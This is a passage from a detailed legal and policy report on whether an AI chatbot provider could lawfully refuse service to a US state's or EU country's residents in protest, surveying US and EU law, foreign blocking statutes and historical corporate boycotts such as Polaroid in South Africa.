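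| Facebook news, Australia | Bargaining with publishers | Eight days in 2021 | Amended before it passed | Pressure |
| Meta news, Canada | Payment to publishers | Since August 2023 | Unchanged; exemption under discussion | Cost and pressure |
| Pornhub, US states | Age checks | From May 2023, state by state | No repeals; more states followed | Cost and pressure |
| Bluesky, Mississippi | Age checks | Under four months in 2025 | Unchanged; minors still excluded | Cost |

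## Could a US provider lawfully refuse the residents of one US state?

A US provider probably could lawfully refuse the residents of one state in most of the country. American law lets businesses turn customers away unless a specific rule forbids it, and very few rules concern the state where a customer lives. The provider in the invented case would face most of its legal risk in Washington, D.C., and perhaps in California. Texas has a law against blocking Texans, but it was written for social media and probably does not cover a chatbot.

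### The freedom to choose customers

The Supreme Court gave the classic statement of this freedom in United States v. Colgate (1919). Colgate, the soap maker, refused to supply dealers who undercut its suggested prices, and the government prosecuted it under the Sherman Act, the main US competition law. The Court sided with Colgate, ruling that a private firm that is not trying to build a monopoly may decide whom to deal with and may announce in advance when it will refuse to sell. The invented provider would be doing much the same by publishing its condition for restoring service. But Colgate settled only what the Sherman Act allows a firm to do alone. Competition law is much stricter about agreements between rivals, and other statutes can restrict a single firm.

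The Constitution's limits on discrimination between Americans from different states bind governments, not private firms. Article IV protects people from one state against unequal treatment in another, the Commerce Clause restricts state laws that favour local business, and the Fourteenth Amendment guarantees equal protection.

Marybelle Archibald, a tourist from California, ran into this rule when she sued a group of Hawaiian hotels over their "kamaaina" rate, a discount for Hawaii residents. In *Archibald v. Cinerama Hawaiian Hotels, Inc.* (1977), Justice Regan rejected her constitutional argument because Hawaii had neither required the discount nor taken part in it. An AI provider acting alone could give the same answer to a constitutional claim. But if federal officials had coerced the provider into cutting off a state whose law they disliked, residents could argue that the refusal was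 the government's act.

Archibald also relied on the common law duty of innkeepers to take in travellers. Regan accepted that an innkeeper who refused a guest without good reason could be sued and even prosecuted in California, but held that the duty did not rule out discounts. The hotels would have rented Archibald a room at the ordinary price. The invented provider excludes people altogether, so it could not rely on that part of the ruling. It would have to argue that refusing someone a chatbot is unlike turning a traveller away at night with no other lodging nearby.

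### Federal civil rights law

Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal public accommodation law, forbids businesses open to the public to refuse customers because of race, colour, religion or national origin. National origin refers to the country that a person or their ancestors came from, so being from a US state such as Ohio would not count.

Title II also applies only to certain places, such as hotels, restaurants and theatres. In *Noah v. AOL Time Warner, Inc* (2003), Saad Noah, a Muslim subscriber from Illinois, sued over anti-Muslim abuse in AOL's chat rooms. A federal court in Virginia called the question of whether a chat room could be such a place novel. It dismissed the claim, holding that Title II covers only physical places.

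Courts have disagreed more about the similar wording of the Americans with Disabilities Act. Ruddy's *Websites, Apps, Accessibility, and Extraterritoriality Under Title III* (2019) describes federal appeals courts as split over whether that Act covers websites and apps. The law firm Crowell reports that in September 2024 a New York judge ruled that it did not cover the website of a coffee company with no physical shops. A claim under Title II of the Civil Rights Act would be harder still, because its list of places leaves out most of the shops and services that the disability law includes.

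Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online firms from liability for publishing other people's content, gives them another defence. Facebook used it when Sikhs for Justice sued under Title II over the blocking of its page in India, allegedly at the Indian government's request. The group lost on appeal in 2017. According to Verdict's *Another Strike Against § 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (2020), no other federal appeals court had by then squarely decided whether Section 230 defeats a Title II claim. The defence would be less useful to an AI provider, because a chatbot writes its own answers and closing an account is not obviously a decision about somebody else's content.

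Section 1981, which dates from 1866, gives everyone within US jurisdiction the same right to make contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens". A chatbot subscription is a contract, so the argument about physical places does not apply. The law bars private firms from refusing customers because of race, including ancestry and ethnic background, but a block on Ohio affects Ohioans of every race. Even if the blocked state had a large Black population, residents would have to prove that the provider intended to discriminate by race. A public announcement blaming the state's legislature for the block would make that very difficult.

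Section 1981 matters more for refusals based on citizenship than for those based on state residence. Courts agree that it bars state governments from discriminating against foreigners, but disagree about private firms. In 1987 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi rejected a claim by an Indian citizen with a green card whom a bank had refused a credit card for not being a US citizen. The appeals court in New York allowed such claims against private parties in 1998, relying partly on a 1991 amendment that expressly covers private discrimination. In 2024 the appeals court for California let a US citizen sue Meta for allegedly preferring foreign workers on visas, so that court reads the section as protecting US citizens as well as foreigners.

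If a provider refused a French student in New York for lacking a US passport, the student would therefore have a good claim, while the same student in Houston might have none. A rule that excluded only Russians is harder to classify, because the Supreme Court has said that Section 1981 does not cover discrimination based solely on country of origin. Section 1981 also could not help people abroad, such as the Claude users in New Zealand, Georgia and Armenia who lost their accounts after showing Russian documents.

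### California's Unruh Act

State public accommodation laws can go further than Title II. The Lawyers' Committee (2019), a civil rights organisation, studied how these laws might apply to online businesses and concluded that some states were ahead and others needed to do more.

California's Unruh Civil Rights Act covers "all business establishments of every kind whatsoever". Its listed grounds include citizenship and immigration status but not residence. A provider that refused a Russian in Los Angeles because of their citizenship would therefore risk violating the Act, unless federal law required the refusal.

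The California courts have sometimes applied the Act to characteristics it doesn't list. In 1970 the state's Supreme Court read it as forbidding any arbitrary exclusion, in a case about a customer with long hair and unconventional clothes. In 1982 the court heard the case of a landlord who refused all families with children, after a lower court had found that children are "rowdier, noisier, more mischievous". Justice Tobriner ruled that the landlord could deal with tenants who misbehaved but could not exclude a whole class because of what some of its members might do. Refused residents could build on this reasoning, since the provider would be excluding them for something their legislature did.

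The same court narrowed the Act in 1991, confining protection to personal characteristics similar to those on the list and asking whether a legitimate business interest justified the exclusion. The provider would argue that an address is not a personal characteristic, because people can move, and that it blocks residents of every race and religion alike. Residents would reply that they should not have to move to use a chatbot. The 1991 decision seems to make the provider's argument somewhat stronger, but no court appears to have ruled on a business that excluded everyone from one state.

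A would-be customer could easily get into court. In *White v. Square, Inc*, Justice Liu (2019) allowed a bankruptcy lawyer, Robert White, to sue the payments company Square without opening an account. Square's terms barred users from taking payments for bankruptcy lawyers. White read them on the website, intending to sign up, and stopped before clicking "Continue". Liu compared this to walking up to a shop and finding a discriminatory sign in the window. Hearing about the policy second-hand would not have been enough. The court expressed no view on whether refusing a profession breaks the Act, so the case gives no guidance on whether refusing a state's residents would.

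A successful plaintiff receives at least $4,000 for each offence, far more than most subscribers could recover under Anthropic's liability cap. If the provider refused to serve Californians, the courts decided that residence was a protected characteristic, and 100,000 residents each won the minimum, damages would total $400 million.

The Act protects people only within California. Archibald argued that the hotels had broken it, and Regan answered that California could not regulate business in Hawaii. An Ohioan might argue that a San Francisco provider made its decision in California and wrote California law into its terms. That argument is untested against an AI provider and would be hard to reconcile with *Archibald*.

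### Washington, D.C.

The District of Columbia's Human Rights Act lists residence as a protected trait. Under the D.C. Council's *Prohibitions*, a business may not deny anyone its services because of their actual or perceived "place of residence or business". The city Office of Human Rights' *Protected Traits by Enforcement Area* (2024) explains the phrase as "the geographical location of home or work". The text is not limited to neighbourhoods within the city, though the drafters may have been thinking mainly of those.

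The Act also covers online firms. The D.C. Council's *Definitions* include anyone who provides a service to a person in the District, whether or not the provider has premises there or charges. The person refused has to be in the District, so the Act would not help an Ohioan at home in Cleveland, but it could help a student from Ohio at a D.C. university who still uses a parent's billing address.

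Whether a provider tests for location or residence therefore matters legally. If the provider blocked only Ohio IP addresses, the student in Washington would keep access and have no grounds for complaint. If it checked billing addresses to enforce the ban on "residents" more accurately, it would refuse a person in the District because of where they live, which the Act forbids. It could avoid this by exempting anyone who connects from the District, though the student would lose access on returning to Ohio.

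The announcement might be unlawful too, because the Act separately forbids publishing a statement that a business will unlawfully refuse someone. The provider would argue that it has a free-speech right to explain its protest.

The Act also protects political affiliation, which it defines as belonging to or endorsing a political party. A block on Ohio would apply to Republicans and Democrats alike, so this protection would add little to a resident's claim, even if the provider objected to the party that controls the legislature.

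### Texas's law against blocking Texans

Texas addressed refusal by location directly in House Bill 20 (HB 20), a 2021 law best known for trying to stop social media companies from removing conservative posts. Under the Texas Legislature's *Civil Practice and Remedies Code* (2021), a platform may not censor people, which includes blocking or banning them, because of their viewpoint or their "geographic location in this state". A social network that shut out Texans until Texas repealed a law would plainly violate HB 20.

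The law applies to platforms with more than 50 million active US users a month. It protects anyone who lives in Texas, does business there, or shares or receives posts there, so a platform could not avoid it by refusing users based on their location instead of their residence. Users and the state attorney general can sue for a court order and their legal costs, but not for damages. Users cannot waive these rights, even by accepting terms that choose another state's law.

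Two technology trade associations, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), sued in September 2021. Robert Pitman, a federal judge in Austin, blocked the main provisions that December, but the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed his decision in 2022.

Judge Oldham, writing for the Fifth Circuit in *NetChoice, L.L.C. v. Paxton* (2022), wrote that corporations have no "freewheeling First Amendment right to censor what people say". He reasoned that a platform that removes a post is not speaking, and that the Texas law regulates its conduct to protect other people's speech. He found support in Section 230, where Congress declined to treat platforms as the speakers of what their users post. Even if removing posts were speech, he concluded, the law would survive because Texas had an important interest in the free exchange of ideas and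 the law did not favour any viewpoint. Judge Leslie Southwick disagreed about the platforms' role, writing that "the majority's perceived censorship is my perceived editing" (quoted in Fisher, *NetChoice v. Paxton*).

The parties said little about the location clause. Oldham noted that the platforms defended a right to remove viewpoints but never claimed a First Amendment right to block people by location. The court therefore did not have to decide whether blocking a state's residents in protest against the state is protected expression.

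In *Moody v. NetChoice* (July 2024), the Supreme Court set aside the Fifth Circuit's judgment and another court's judgment on a similar Florida law. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion treated a platform's choices about what to show in its main feed as protected speech, but the Court did not strike down either law. The associations had asked for HB 20 to be invalidated as a whole, which required a court to determine everything the law covers and compare its unconstitutional uses with its legitimate ones. The Texas Tribune (2024) reports that the justices asked whether HB 20 might extend to services such as Etsy, Uber or Gmail.

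The Fifth Circuit sent the case back to Pitman's court in November 2024 to gather more facts. According to CCIA's *Litigation to Protect Online Speech*, the associations added a challenge to the law as applied to particular services in January 2025, and filed a brief in August 2025 on which services it covers. The case was still open at the end of November 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *NetChoice LLC v. Paxton*, which also lists a related proceeding in Rhode Island with a 2026 docket number. NetChoice says *Moody* left the injunction in place.

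In its remand, the Fifth Circuit asked the lower court to consider severability, meaning whether parts of a law can remain in force if others are struck down. This could matter for refusals by location. *Moody* weakens the case for the viewpoint rules, but the location clause might survive without them, because a ban on blocking Texans does not control which opinions a platform carries.

Even if the law survived, it probably would not protect chatbot users. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2021) defines a social media platform as one that "enables users to communicate with other users" for the primary purpose of posting material. Someone using a chatbot is mostly communicating with a machine. Shared conversations and group chats complicate this a little, but they are not the product's main purpose. The law would apply more readily to a chatbot built into a social network,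 such as Grok on X, if X refused Texans the whole network.

### Could a chatbot owe everyone a duty to serve?

A state could argue that a popular chatbot should be a common carrier, a business such as a railway or telephone company that must serve the public without discrimination. Judge Oldham made this argument for social media, but the other two judges did not join that part of the opinion.

Under the historical test, courts asked whether a firm offered its service to everyone on the same terms, and whether the service was "affected with a public interest", meaning that it played a central part in economic and social life. A Nebraska court used this reasoning in 1885 to make a telephone company install a telephone for a lawyer it had refused. Legislatures passed similar rules for the telegraph, partly because Western Union had discriminated against messages about strikes.

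A large chatbot easily meets the first part, since anyone in a supported place can accept the standard terms. The second part is more debatable. Users can switch to a rival, but the Supreme Court let Illinois fix the rates of Chicago's grain elevators in the 1870s, even though nine firms controlled the fourteen elevators.

The comparison is also weaker because a telephone company carries its customers' words, while a chatbot composes its own. In addition, a carrier's duty usually applies where it operates, so it stops a railway from turning away one passenger on a line but does not, by itself, oblige the railway to run a line into Ohio. Regulators have sometimes been able to stop a carrier from abandoning an existing route, but the Supreme Court limited that power in 1920, when it ruled that Louisiana could not force a company to run a railway at a loss. The invented provider could not rely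 on that ruling because it would not be losing money in Ohio.

Justice Clarence Thomas has suggested more than once, including in *Moody*, that common-carrier rules may suit some online platforms. He was describing what governments might do, and no court appears to have imposed common-carrier duties on a chatbot provider.

A newer model is the executive order against "politicized or unlawful debanking" that President Donald Trump signed in August 2025. It covers financial firms that restrict services because of a customer's political or religious beliefs, or because the firm objects politically to the customer's lawful business. The order told federal regulators to drop "reputation risk" from their guidance, since officials believed that banks used it as an excuse to refuse controversial customers. It also told regulators to look for firms that had engaged in such debanking and consider penalties.

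The order would not help the Ohioans. It works through agencies that already supervise banks, and no equivalent agency licenses chatbots. It also covers refusals based on a customer's beliefs or occupation, whereas the provider would be refusing Ohioans because of where they live. Florida and Tennessee have passed laws against political refusals by financial firms, which a legislature could use as a starting point for a law on AI.

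### What the targeted state could do in return

The state's quickest response would be to stop buying the provider's models for its agencies and public universities, and to ask contractors to stop using them on state work. A government has wide freedom to choose its suppliers, though the Supreme Court ruled in 1996 that it generally may not drop a contractor to punish political speech. The threat might not change the mind of a provider that has already decided to give up the state's consumer market, unless it wanted to keep its public contracts.

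The attorney general could investigate under the state's consumer protection law, which typically forbids unfair or deceptive practices. Annual subscribers who lost access without a refund would give the attorney general a good case. The attorney general of the District of Columbia sued Amazon in December 2024, alleging that it had secretly stopped using its fastest deliveries in two ZIP codes while still charging Prime members there the full price. Secrecy was central to that complaint. A provider that announced its block and refunded everyone would be harder to sue successfully, but it would still have to answer demands for documents and pay lawyers.

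The legislature could also add residence to its public accommodation law, as the District has done, or pass a law modeled on an earlier Texas bill. That 2021 bill contained the same location clause as HB 20 but applied it to any "interactive computer service". Federal law uses that phrase for services that give many users access to a server, which describes a hosted chatbot well.

The provider would challenge such a law on free-speech grounds and probably under the Commerce Clause, which the associations also cited in their original complaint against HB 20. States can normally set conditions for companies that choose to do business there. Forcing a company to stay is much more unusual, and the courts have not settled whether a state may do this to an online service based elsewhere.

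Courts may not protect the provider from every kind of state retaliation. After Disney criticised a Florida law limiting classroom discussion of sexual orientation, the state took control of the special district that governed the land around Disney World. Disney sued, claiming the state was punishing it for its speech. A federal judge dismissed the case in January 2024, partly because courts generally do not examine legislators' motives when a law is constitutional on its face. The parties later settled. An AI provider with data centres or tax breaks in the state would be exposed to similar retaliation.

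### The invented case, route by route

| Legal route | Would it help residents of the blocked state? | Have the courts decided? |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional equality clauses | No, unless a government was behind the refusal | Yes, they do not bind private firms |
| Title II | No, residence is not a listed ground | Little doubt on residence; disagreement over websites under the similar disability law |
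| Section 1981 | No, though it may help people refused for their citizenship | Appeals courts disagree about citizenship and private firms |
| Unruh Act | Perhaps, if the blocked state is California | No ruling found on exclusion by state of residence |
| D.C. Human Rights Act | Yes, for those in the District, if the provider tests residence | No ruling found on a block like this |
| Texas's HB 20 | Probably not, because a chatbot is not a social media platform | No ruling on the location clause |
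| Common-carrier duty | Not without a new law | No ruling found on chatbots |
| Banking order | No, it covers financial firms | The question has not come up |

A provider could reduce most of these risks by acting alone, blocking by location instead of residence, and refunding its subscribers. It could then probably refuse service lawfully in any state except California, where the outcome would be uncertain. However, blocking by location would wrongly exclude more people in neighbouring states. The target state could also change the law after the provider announced its refusal, and a court would then have to decide whether a state can compel a chatbot provider to serve its residents.

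## What do European and other foreign laws say about refusing customers by country?

American public accommodation law rarely stops businesses from refusing customers because of where they live. European Union law restricts such refusals within the EU, because the single market depends on firms treating customers from its 27 member countries alike. A US provider that serves Europeans therefore faces a strict rule if it singles out one member country, but hardly any restriction if it withdraws from all of them.

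### The Geo-blocking Regulation

The strict rule comes from *Regulation (EU) 2018/302 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), usually called the Geo-blocking Regulation, which has applied since December 2018. It binds companies directly, so EU countries don't have to pass their own versions. It also covers traders based outside the EU that operate there, including a provider selling from San Francisco.

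Under Article 3, a trader may not block customers from its website or app because of their nationality, residence or place of establishment (the country where a business is based). It also needs a customer's consent to redirect them to another country's version of the site. According to the preamble, giving customers access to the site does not in itself oblige the trader to sell them anything.

Article 4, which covers sales, lists three situations in which a trader must accept customers from other member countries on the same terms as local ones. One is the sale of "electronically supplied services", which reach the customer over the internet and run almost automatically. The preamble gives cloud services, web hosting and search engines as examples, and a hosted chatbot seems to fit. A Hungarian who buys a fridge from a German shop may have to collect it in Germany, but a chatbot needs no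 delivery, so a Hungarian who subscribes on German terms can use it in Budapest.

Under Article 5, a provider that accepts Visa debit cards can't refuse one because a Hungarian bank issued it. Under the preamble, relying on a customer's IP address, delivery address or choice of language can be indirect discrimination. Testing location instead of residence could protect a provider in Washington, D.C., but would therefore do little to protect it in the EU.

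Article 4 exempts services whose main feature is access to copyright works, such as music streaming and e-books. Film and television streaming fall outside the Regulation entirely. The exemption probably doesn't cover chatbots. A provider might argue that a chatbot gives access to software, which copyright protects, but cloud services also run on copyright software, and the preamble lists them as subject to Article 4. People also use chatbots mainly for their answers. Even if a chatbot were exempt from Article 4, Articles 3 and 5 would still apply.

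So would Article 20 of the Services Directive, a 2006 law that each member country had to write into its own legislation. It bars a provider's standard terms from discriminating by nationality or residence unless objective criteria directly justify the difference. For example, a firm might charge more because a distant customer costs more to serve. A quarrel with the customer's government would be a weak justification, because it is unrelated to the cost or difficulty of serving them. The Directive covers only providers established in the EU, but OpenAI and Anthropic both deal with European consumers through Irish companies.

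The Regulation protects a business only when it buys on standard terms for its own use. A law office in Debrecen whose staff use a chatbot would qualify. A start-up that sells an app built on the provider's API would not, because it is passing the service on. A large company that negotiated its own contract would not qualify either. The start-up might have a stronger claim under the Services Directive, which covers anyone who uses a service for professional purposes.

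Under the Regulation, a Russian citizen who lives in Berlin counts as a customer because Germany is a member country. The wording of Article 3 seems to forbid Anthropic's Irish company from closing this person's account solely because of their Russian citizenship, although the drafters were mostly thinking of customers from other member countries. A Berlin firm with a Shanghai owner would have a weaker claim, because the firm itself is established in Germany and the Regulation does not mention ownership.

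### Refusing Hungary, then refusing everyone

Suppose Hungary passes a law an AI provider dislikes. The provider could comply cheaply, but it announces that Hungarian residents may not use its chatbot until the law is gone. It continues to serve the other 26 EU countries.

This probably breaks the Regulation. The provider blocks people from its app because they live in Hungary, which Article 3 forbids. It also refuses them a service it sells on standard terms to Austrians, which Article 4 forbids. The provider can close its Hungarian site, stop advertising in Hungary and end Hungarian-language support, because the Regulation lets traders make different offers in different countries. But it would have to let Hungarians sign up through the Austrian site.

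The provider's best defence would be that EU law, or a national law consistent with it, required the block. This exception covers only refusals necessary for compliance, and this provider could comply with the Hungarian law and still serve Hungarians. OpenAI could probably have relied on the exception in Italy in 2023, when the regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. A firm that uses the exception must also explain its reasons clearly to the people it blocks. This provider's announcement would further weaken its defence, because it gives pressure on the legislature as the reason.

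If the provider instead leaves the whole EU, it again treats Hungarians and Austrians alike, and there is no local customer whose terms a Hungarian could demand. The Regulation covers traders operating within the Union, so it would no longer apply to the provider.

The Regulation's stated purpose is to remove barriers between member countries, and its preamble disclaims any duty to deal. This suggests that a provider may block the whole EU, even though Article 3, read literally, forbids blocking people because of where they live. Some American websites have shut out all EU visitors for years to avoid the GDPR, and no authority appears to have used the Regulation against them. Apple and Meta likewise withheld AI products from the whole EU at once.

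A provider that wanted to punish Hungary, with about 9.5 million people, could lawfully do so only by giving up the whole EU market of about 450 million consumers. That protects small member countries quite well, though it would not deter a provider in a dispute with the EU itself.

Britain dropped the Regulation when it left the single market at the end of 2020. The Equality Act 2010 still forbids businesses to refuse customers because of their nationality or national origins, but residence is not a protected characteristic. A British court would therefore be much more likely to find a ban on French citizens unlawful than a ban on connections from France.

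### Who enforces the Regulation

Each member country appoints its own enforcement body and sets its own penalties, with uneven results. Radio Prague International's *Czech inspectorate begins crackdown on ‘geo-blocking’ by online retailers* (2020) reported cases against three online shops, which the inspectors did not name. Authorities can also act together against a large firm, as in November 2024, when the EU gave Apple a month to respond to complaints about its App Store and other media services, where customers could pay only with cards issued in the country where they had registered their account.

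The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its first review of the Regulation in November 2020. It found that websites were blocking and redirecting customers less often, but that most member countries had been slow to give their enforcement bodies the necessary powers. The Commission thought it was too early to change the copyright exception. The European Court of Auditors (2025), which checks how EU policies work in practice, found that poor awareness and weak enforcement were still limiting the Regulation's effect.

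The Commission began a second evaluation of the EU's geo-blocking rules in February 2025. It planned to adopt its report in the second quarter of 2026, according to MLex's *EU geo-blocking rules open for feedback ahead of 2026 overhaul* (2025), but does not appear to have published it yet.

Penalties could become much heavier under an enforcement reform that the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, alongside a separate Digital Fairness Act against manipulative online practices. Benton (2026), in *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*, reports that fines could reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Parliament and the member countries still have to agree to the reform, and it isn't yet clear whether fines that large would apply to geo-blocking.

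### Cutting off people who have already paid

A provider that leaves the whole EU still has contracts with its existing customers there. European consumer law would make a sudden exit more expensive, though it would not require the provider to stay.

The Unfair Terms Directive of 1993 applies to terms that a consumer had no chance to negotiate. Such a term does not bind the consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the two sides. An annex lists terms that may be unfair, including ones that let the seller end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice when it has no serious grounds, and ones that let the seller keep money for services it has not yet supplied. If a firm directs its business to the consumer's home country, a clause choosing Californian law does not remove that country's mandatory protections.

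Anthropic seems to have written its European terms with these rules in mind. Consumers in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) and Switzerland contract with Anthropic Ireland. The version of the European terms dated 8 October 2025 is noticeably more favorable to consumers than the American one.

| | US consumer terms | European consumer terms |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a subscription when the customer has done nothing wrong | At any time, without notice, with a refund of the unused part | 30 days' written notice, with a refund of the unused part |
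| Cutting off access without notice | For any reason | For a suspected serious breach, a legal requirement or security |
| Changing the terms | Continued use counts as agreement | Usually 30 days' notice, with a refund for customers who leave |
| Cap on liability | $100 or six months' payments, whichever is greater | €100 or six months' payments, whichever is greater, unless the law forbids a limit |
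| Law and courts | California, San Francisco | Ireland, or the consumer's local court |

Anthropic's European terms do not list political disagreement as a ground for immediate cut-off, so a subscriber in Vienna should get 30 days' warning. But they contain the same clause about supported regions as the American terms. If Anthropic removed Austria from its list, subscribers there would technically be in breach the next time they logged in, and customers cut off for a serious breach get neither notice nor a refund. A court would probably reject that reading, because the customers would have broken the contract without changing their behaviour, and the Unfair Terms Directive requires courts to read ambiguous consumer terms in the consumer's favour.

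The Digital Content Directive (2019/770) lets a firm change an ongoing digital service, beyond what is needed to keep it working as promised, only if the contract gives a valid reason for the change. If the change does the customer more than minor harm, the firm must give advance notice and let the customer leave within 30 days, with a refund for the remaining period. The Directive also protects many people who provide personal data instead of paying, including a good share of free chatbot users.

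Removing one model while keeping the rest of the service would probably count as a change of this kind. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, it could point to a government order, and its European terms mention legal requirements but not protest. A provider that removed its best model from Europe to influence a vote in Brussels would therefore find it harder to show a valid reason.

A complete exit looks more like ending the contract, which the Directive mostly leaves to national law. If the provider stopped partway through a paid month, it would have failed to supply the service and would owe the money back. It would also have to return, free and on request, material the customer had created, such as uploaded files and probably chat histories.

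These consumer rules do little for business customers, but the Data Act, an EU regulation that has applied since September 2025, gives them a right to move from one cloud service to another. The customer gives up to two months' notice. The old provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, and must help and keep the service running during that time. If the move is technically impossible within 30 days, the provider can take up to seven months.

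The Act's right to switch was designed for customers whose providers make it hard to leave, and it is unclear how well it works when a provider ends their service. Anthropic has copied the switching procedure into its European consumer terms. Switching ordinarily takes about three months under those terms, but Anthropic can end a subscription with only 30 days' notice. A customer who asked to switch on the day the notice arrived could argue that Anthropic had to keep serving them until the switch was complete. Anthropic could answer that it promises to continue the service only "in accordance with the Terms", which include its right to end the subscription. No court appears to have decided this question.

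Even a customer that switches providers successfully can take only its own data. A bank, for example, could take its prompts and conversation logs but not the model, so it would have to test its help desk again on a different one.

### Bank Melli and the EU's blocking statute

The EU's blocking statute, Regulation 2271/96, can also forbid a refusal. The EU adopted it in 1996, after the United States passed laws that penalised foreign companies for doing business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. EU companies may not comply with the American laws listed in its annex, and can sue for losses that those laws cause them. A company that would suffer serious damage by disobeying them can ask the Commission for permission to comply. The EU updated the list in August 2018, after President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran.

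The leading case began three months later, in November 2018, just after US sanctions on Iran returned in full. The Hamburg branch of Iran's state-owned Bank Melli depended on Telekom Deutschland for its telephone and internet lines. Telekom cancelled all the bank's contracts without notice and sent identical letters to at least four other firms with links to Iran. When a Hamburg court ordered it to keep the service running until the normal notice period ended, Telekom cancelled again with ordinary notice and gave no reasons. Telekom's parent company earned about half its turnover in the United States.

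In *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (C-124/20), the EU's Court of Justice held in December 2021 that the EU's blocking statute applies even if no American official has ordered a company to do anything. A company that cuts off a customer out of caution can therefore still break the law.

Telekom argued that German law let it end a contract without giving a reason, and the court accepted that the statute does not take this freedom away. But a customer can rarely prove why a firm dropped it, since the firm holds the evidence. The court therefore ruled that if the available evidence suggests at first sight that the firm was complying with the listed American laws, the firm has to prove that it had another reason, such as unpaid bills or a decision to close a whole line of business. If it fails, a national court can cancel the termination, but must first weigh the losses the firm would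 suffer by continuing the contract and consider whether the firm had asked the Commission for permission to comply with the American laws.

Anthropic Ireland is an EU company, so the statute binds it. If it closed the account of an Iranian bank's Hamburg branch, its terms could be used as evidence against it, because they exclude anyone on the US Treasury's sanctions list. But keeping the customer could expose its American parent to US penalties. The statute does not resolve this conflict, and companies in Telekom's position have tended to fear the Treasury more than their own governments.

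The blocking statute would not have helped Europeans in June 2026, because its annex covers laws on Cuba and Iran, not general American export controls. It also would not stop a provider from refusing a country in protest, because the provider would not be complying with any sanctions. In 2025, members of the European Parliament called for the US sanctions on the International Criminal Court to be added to the annex, which would have made the statute relevant to Microsoft's dealings with the court.

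### China and Russia

China introduced two similar measures in 2021. In January, the Ministry of Commerce issued blocking rules that let it order people not to comply with a particular foreign law. If somebody complies anyway, a Chinese company that loses money as a result can sue. The ministry issued no such order in the first four years. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which followed in June, applies without an order. Article 12 forbids any organisation or person to carry out, or help carry out, a foreign state's discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens or companies.

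Chinese courts have begun to apply Article 12. A Chinese engineering company sued a foreign client in the Nanjing Maritime Court after the client cited American sanctions as its reason for withholding payment. The parties settled in 2024 and the client paid. In March 2025 the government issued regulations for applying the law, including restrictions on trade and data transfers for organisations on its sanctions list.

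Anthropic's ownership rule does not obviously fall under Article 12. No American sanction requires Anthropic to refuse an ordinary Chinese-owned firm in Singapore, so the company is applying its own policy, not a foreign state's measure. A Chinese court might disagree, because Anthropic justified the rule partly by American strategic interests.

China can also punish refusals that firms choose themselves. Its "unreliable entity list", created in 2020, covers foreign companies that cut off Chinese businesses in ways the government considers discriminatory. In February 2025 China added PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, accusing it of boycotting cotton from Xinjiang, where the United States says the authorities use forced labour. PVH was vulnerable because it makes and sells clothes in China. Anthropic sells nothing there, so a listing would do it little harm, but Microsoft and Amazon,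 which resell its models, both have business in China to protect.

Russian courts have punished Google heavily for refusing service, but they have not been able to make it restore that service. In 2020 Google closed the account of Tsargrad, a nationalist television channel whose owner was under US sanctions. A Moscow court ordered Google to restore the channel and imposed a daily fine that kept doubling. Other broadcasters won similar orders after Google blocked Russian state media in 2022. Bailiffs seized the bank accounts of Google's Russian subsidiary that year, and the subsidiary filed for bankruptcy. By October 2024 the fines had reached about two undecillion roubles, a 2 followed by 36 zeros, which is far more money than exists.

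## What did past corporate boycotts of states and countries achieve?

Google's fight with the Russian courts was a small part of a wider corporate withdrawal from Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, more than a thousand foreign companies said they would leave the country or cut back there. Most were objecting to the invasion, whereas Aylo had objected in Utah to a law on its own products.

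Some companies left South Africa over apartheid, the system of racial segregation that its white minority government enforced until the early 1990s. Others boycotted North Carolina in 2016 over a law restricting which public bathrooms transgender people could use.

### Polaroid and the passbooks

Apartheid relied on the passbook, an identity document that Black South Africans had to carry and that restricted where they could live and work. In 1970 Ken Williams and Caroline Hunter, two Black employees of the American camera company Polaroid, discovered that the South African government was using Polaroid products to make passbook photographs. According to the African Activist Archive's *Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement*, they founded a group that demanded that Polaroid stop all sales to South Africa until apartheid ended.

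Polaroid sent a delegation to South Africa, then banned sales to the government, including the army and police. It kept selling to the public through a local distributor, where it promised higher wages and more training. The workers' group called for a consumer boycott of Polaroid and claimed in a 1971 statement that this had cost the company $15 million (Science for the People's *Press Release from Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement*, 1972), a figure the group had an incentive to overstate.

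The compromise lasted until 21 November 1977, when Polaroid cut all its ties with South Africa after Robert Lenzner of the Boston Globe reported that the distributor was breaking its agreement. UW Oshkosh's *Polaroid presence in South Africa*, which summarises a radio programme on the case, calls Polaroid the first major American firm to withdraw for political reasons. The workers had described Polaroid as the only supplier of instant pass photographs, but the pass laws stayed in force until 1986, so the government evidently managed without Polaroid.

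### IBM, Kodak and the exits of the 1980s

Most American firms stayed in South Africa for years after Polaroid left. Many signed the Sullivan Principles, a code that Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister on the board of General Motors, drew up in 1977. Signatories promised to desegregate their workplaces, give equal pay for equal work and train Black employees for better jobs. This helped some workers, but American firms employed only a small share of South Africans, and the code mostly covered the firms' own workplaces. In 1985 Sullivan gave the government two years to end apartheid. It didn't, and in June 1987 he urged every American company to leave.

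Many American companies had already left South Africa when IBM announced its withdrawal in October 1986. The Los Angeles Times' *IBM Pulling Out of South Africa* cites a research group's count of seven departures in 1984, 39 in 1985 and 22 in 1986 up to IBM's announcement, with 244 companies remaining. American investment had halved since 1981, to $1.3 billion.

Campaigners in the United States had pushed hard for this, and in October 1986 Congress imposed sanctions over President Reagan's veto. But South Africa had also become a worse place to do business. Analysts thought Kodak's sales there had dropped by 40% to 50% before it decided to leave, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Kodak to quit S. Africa*, so leaving cost it much less than it would have a few years earlier.

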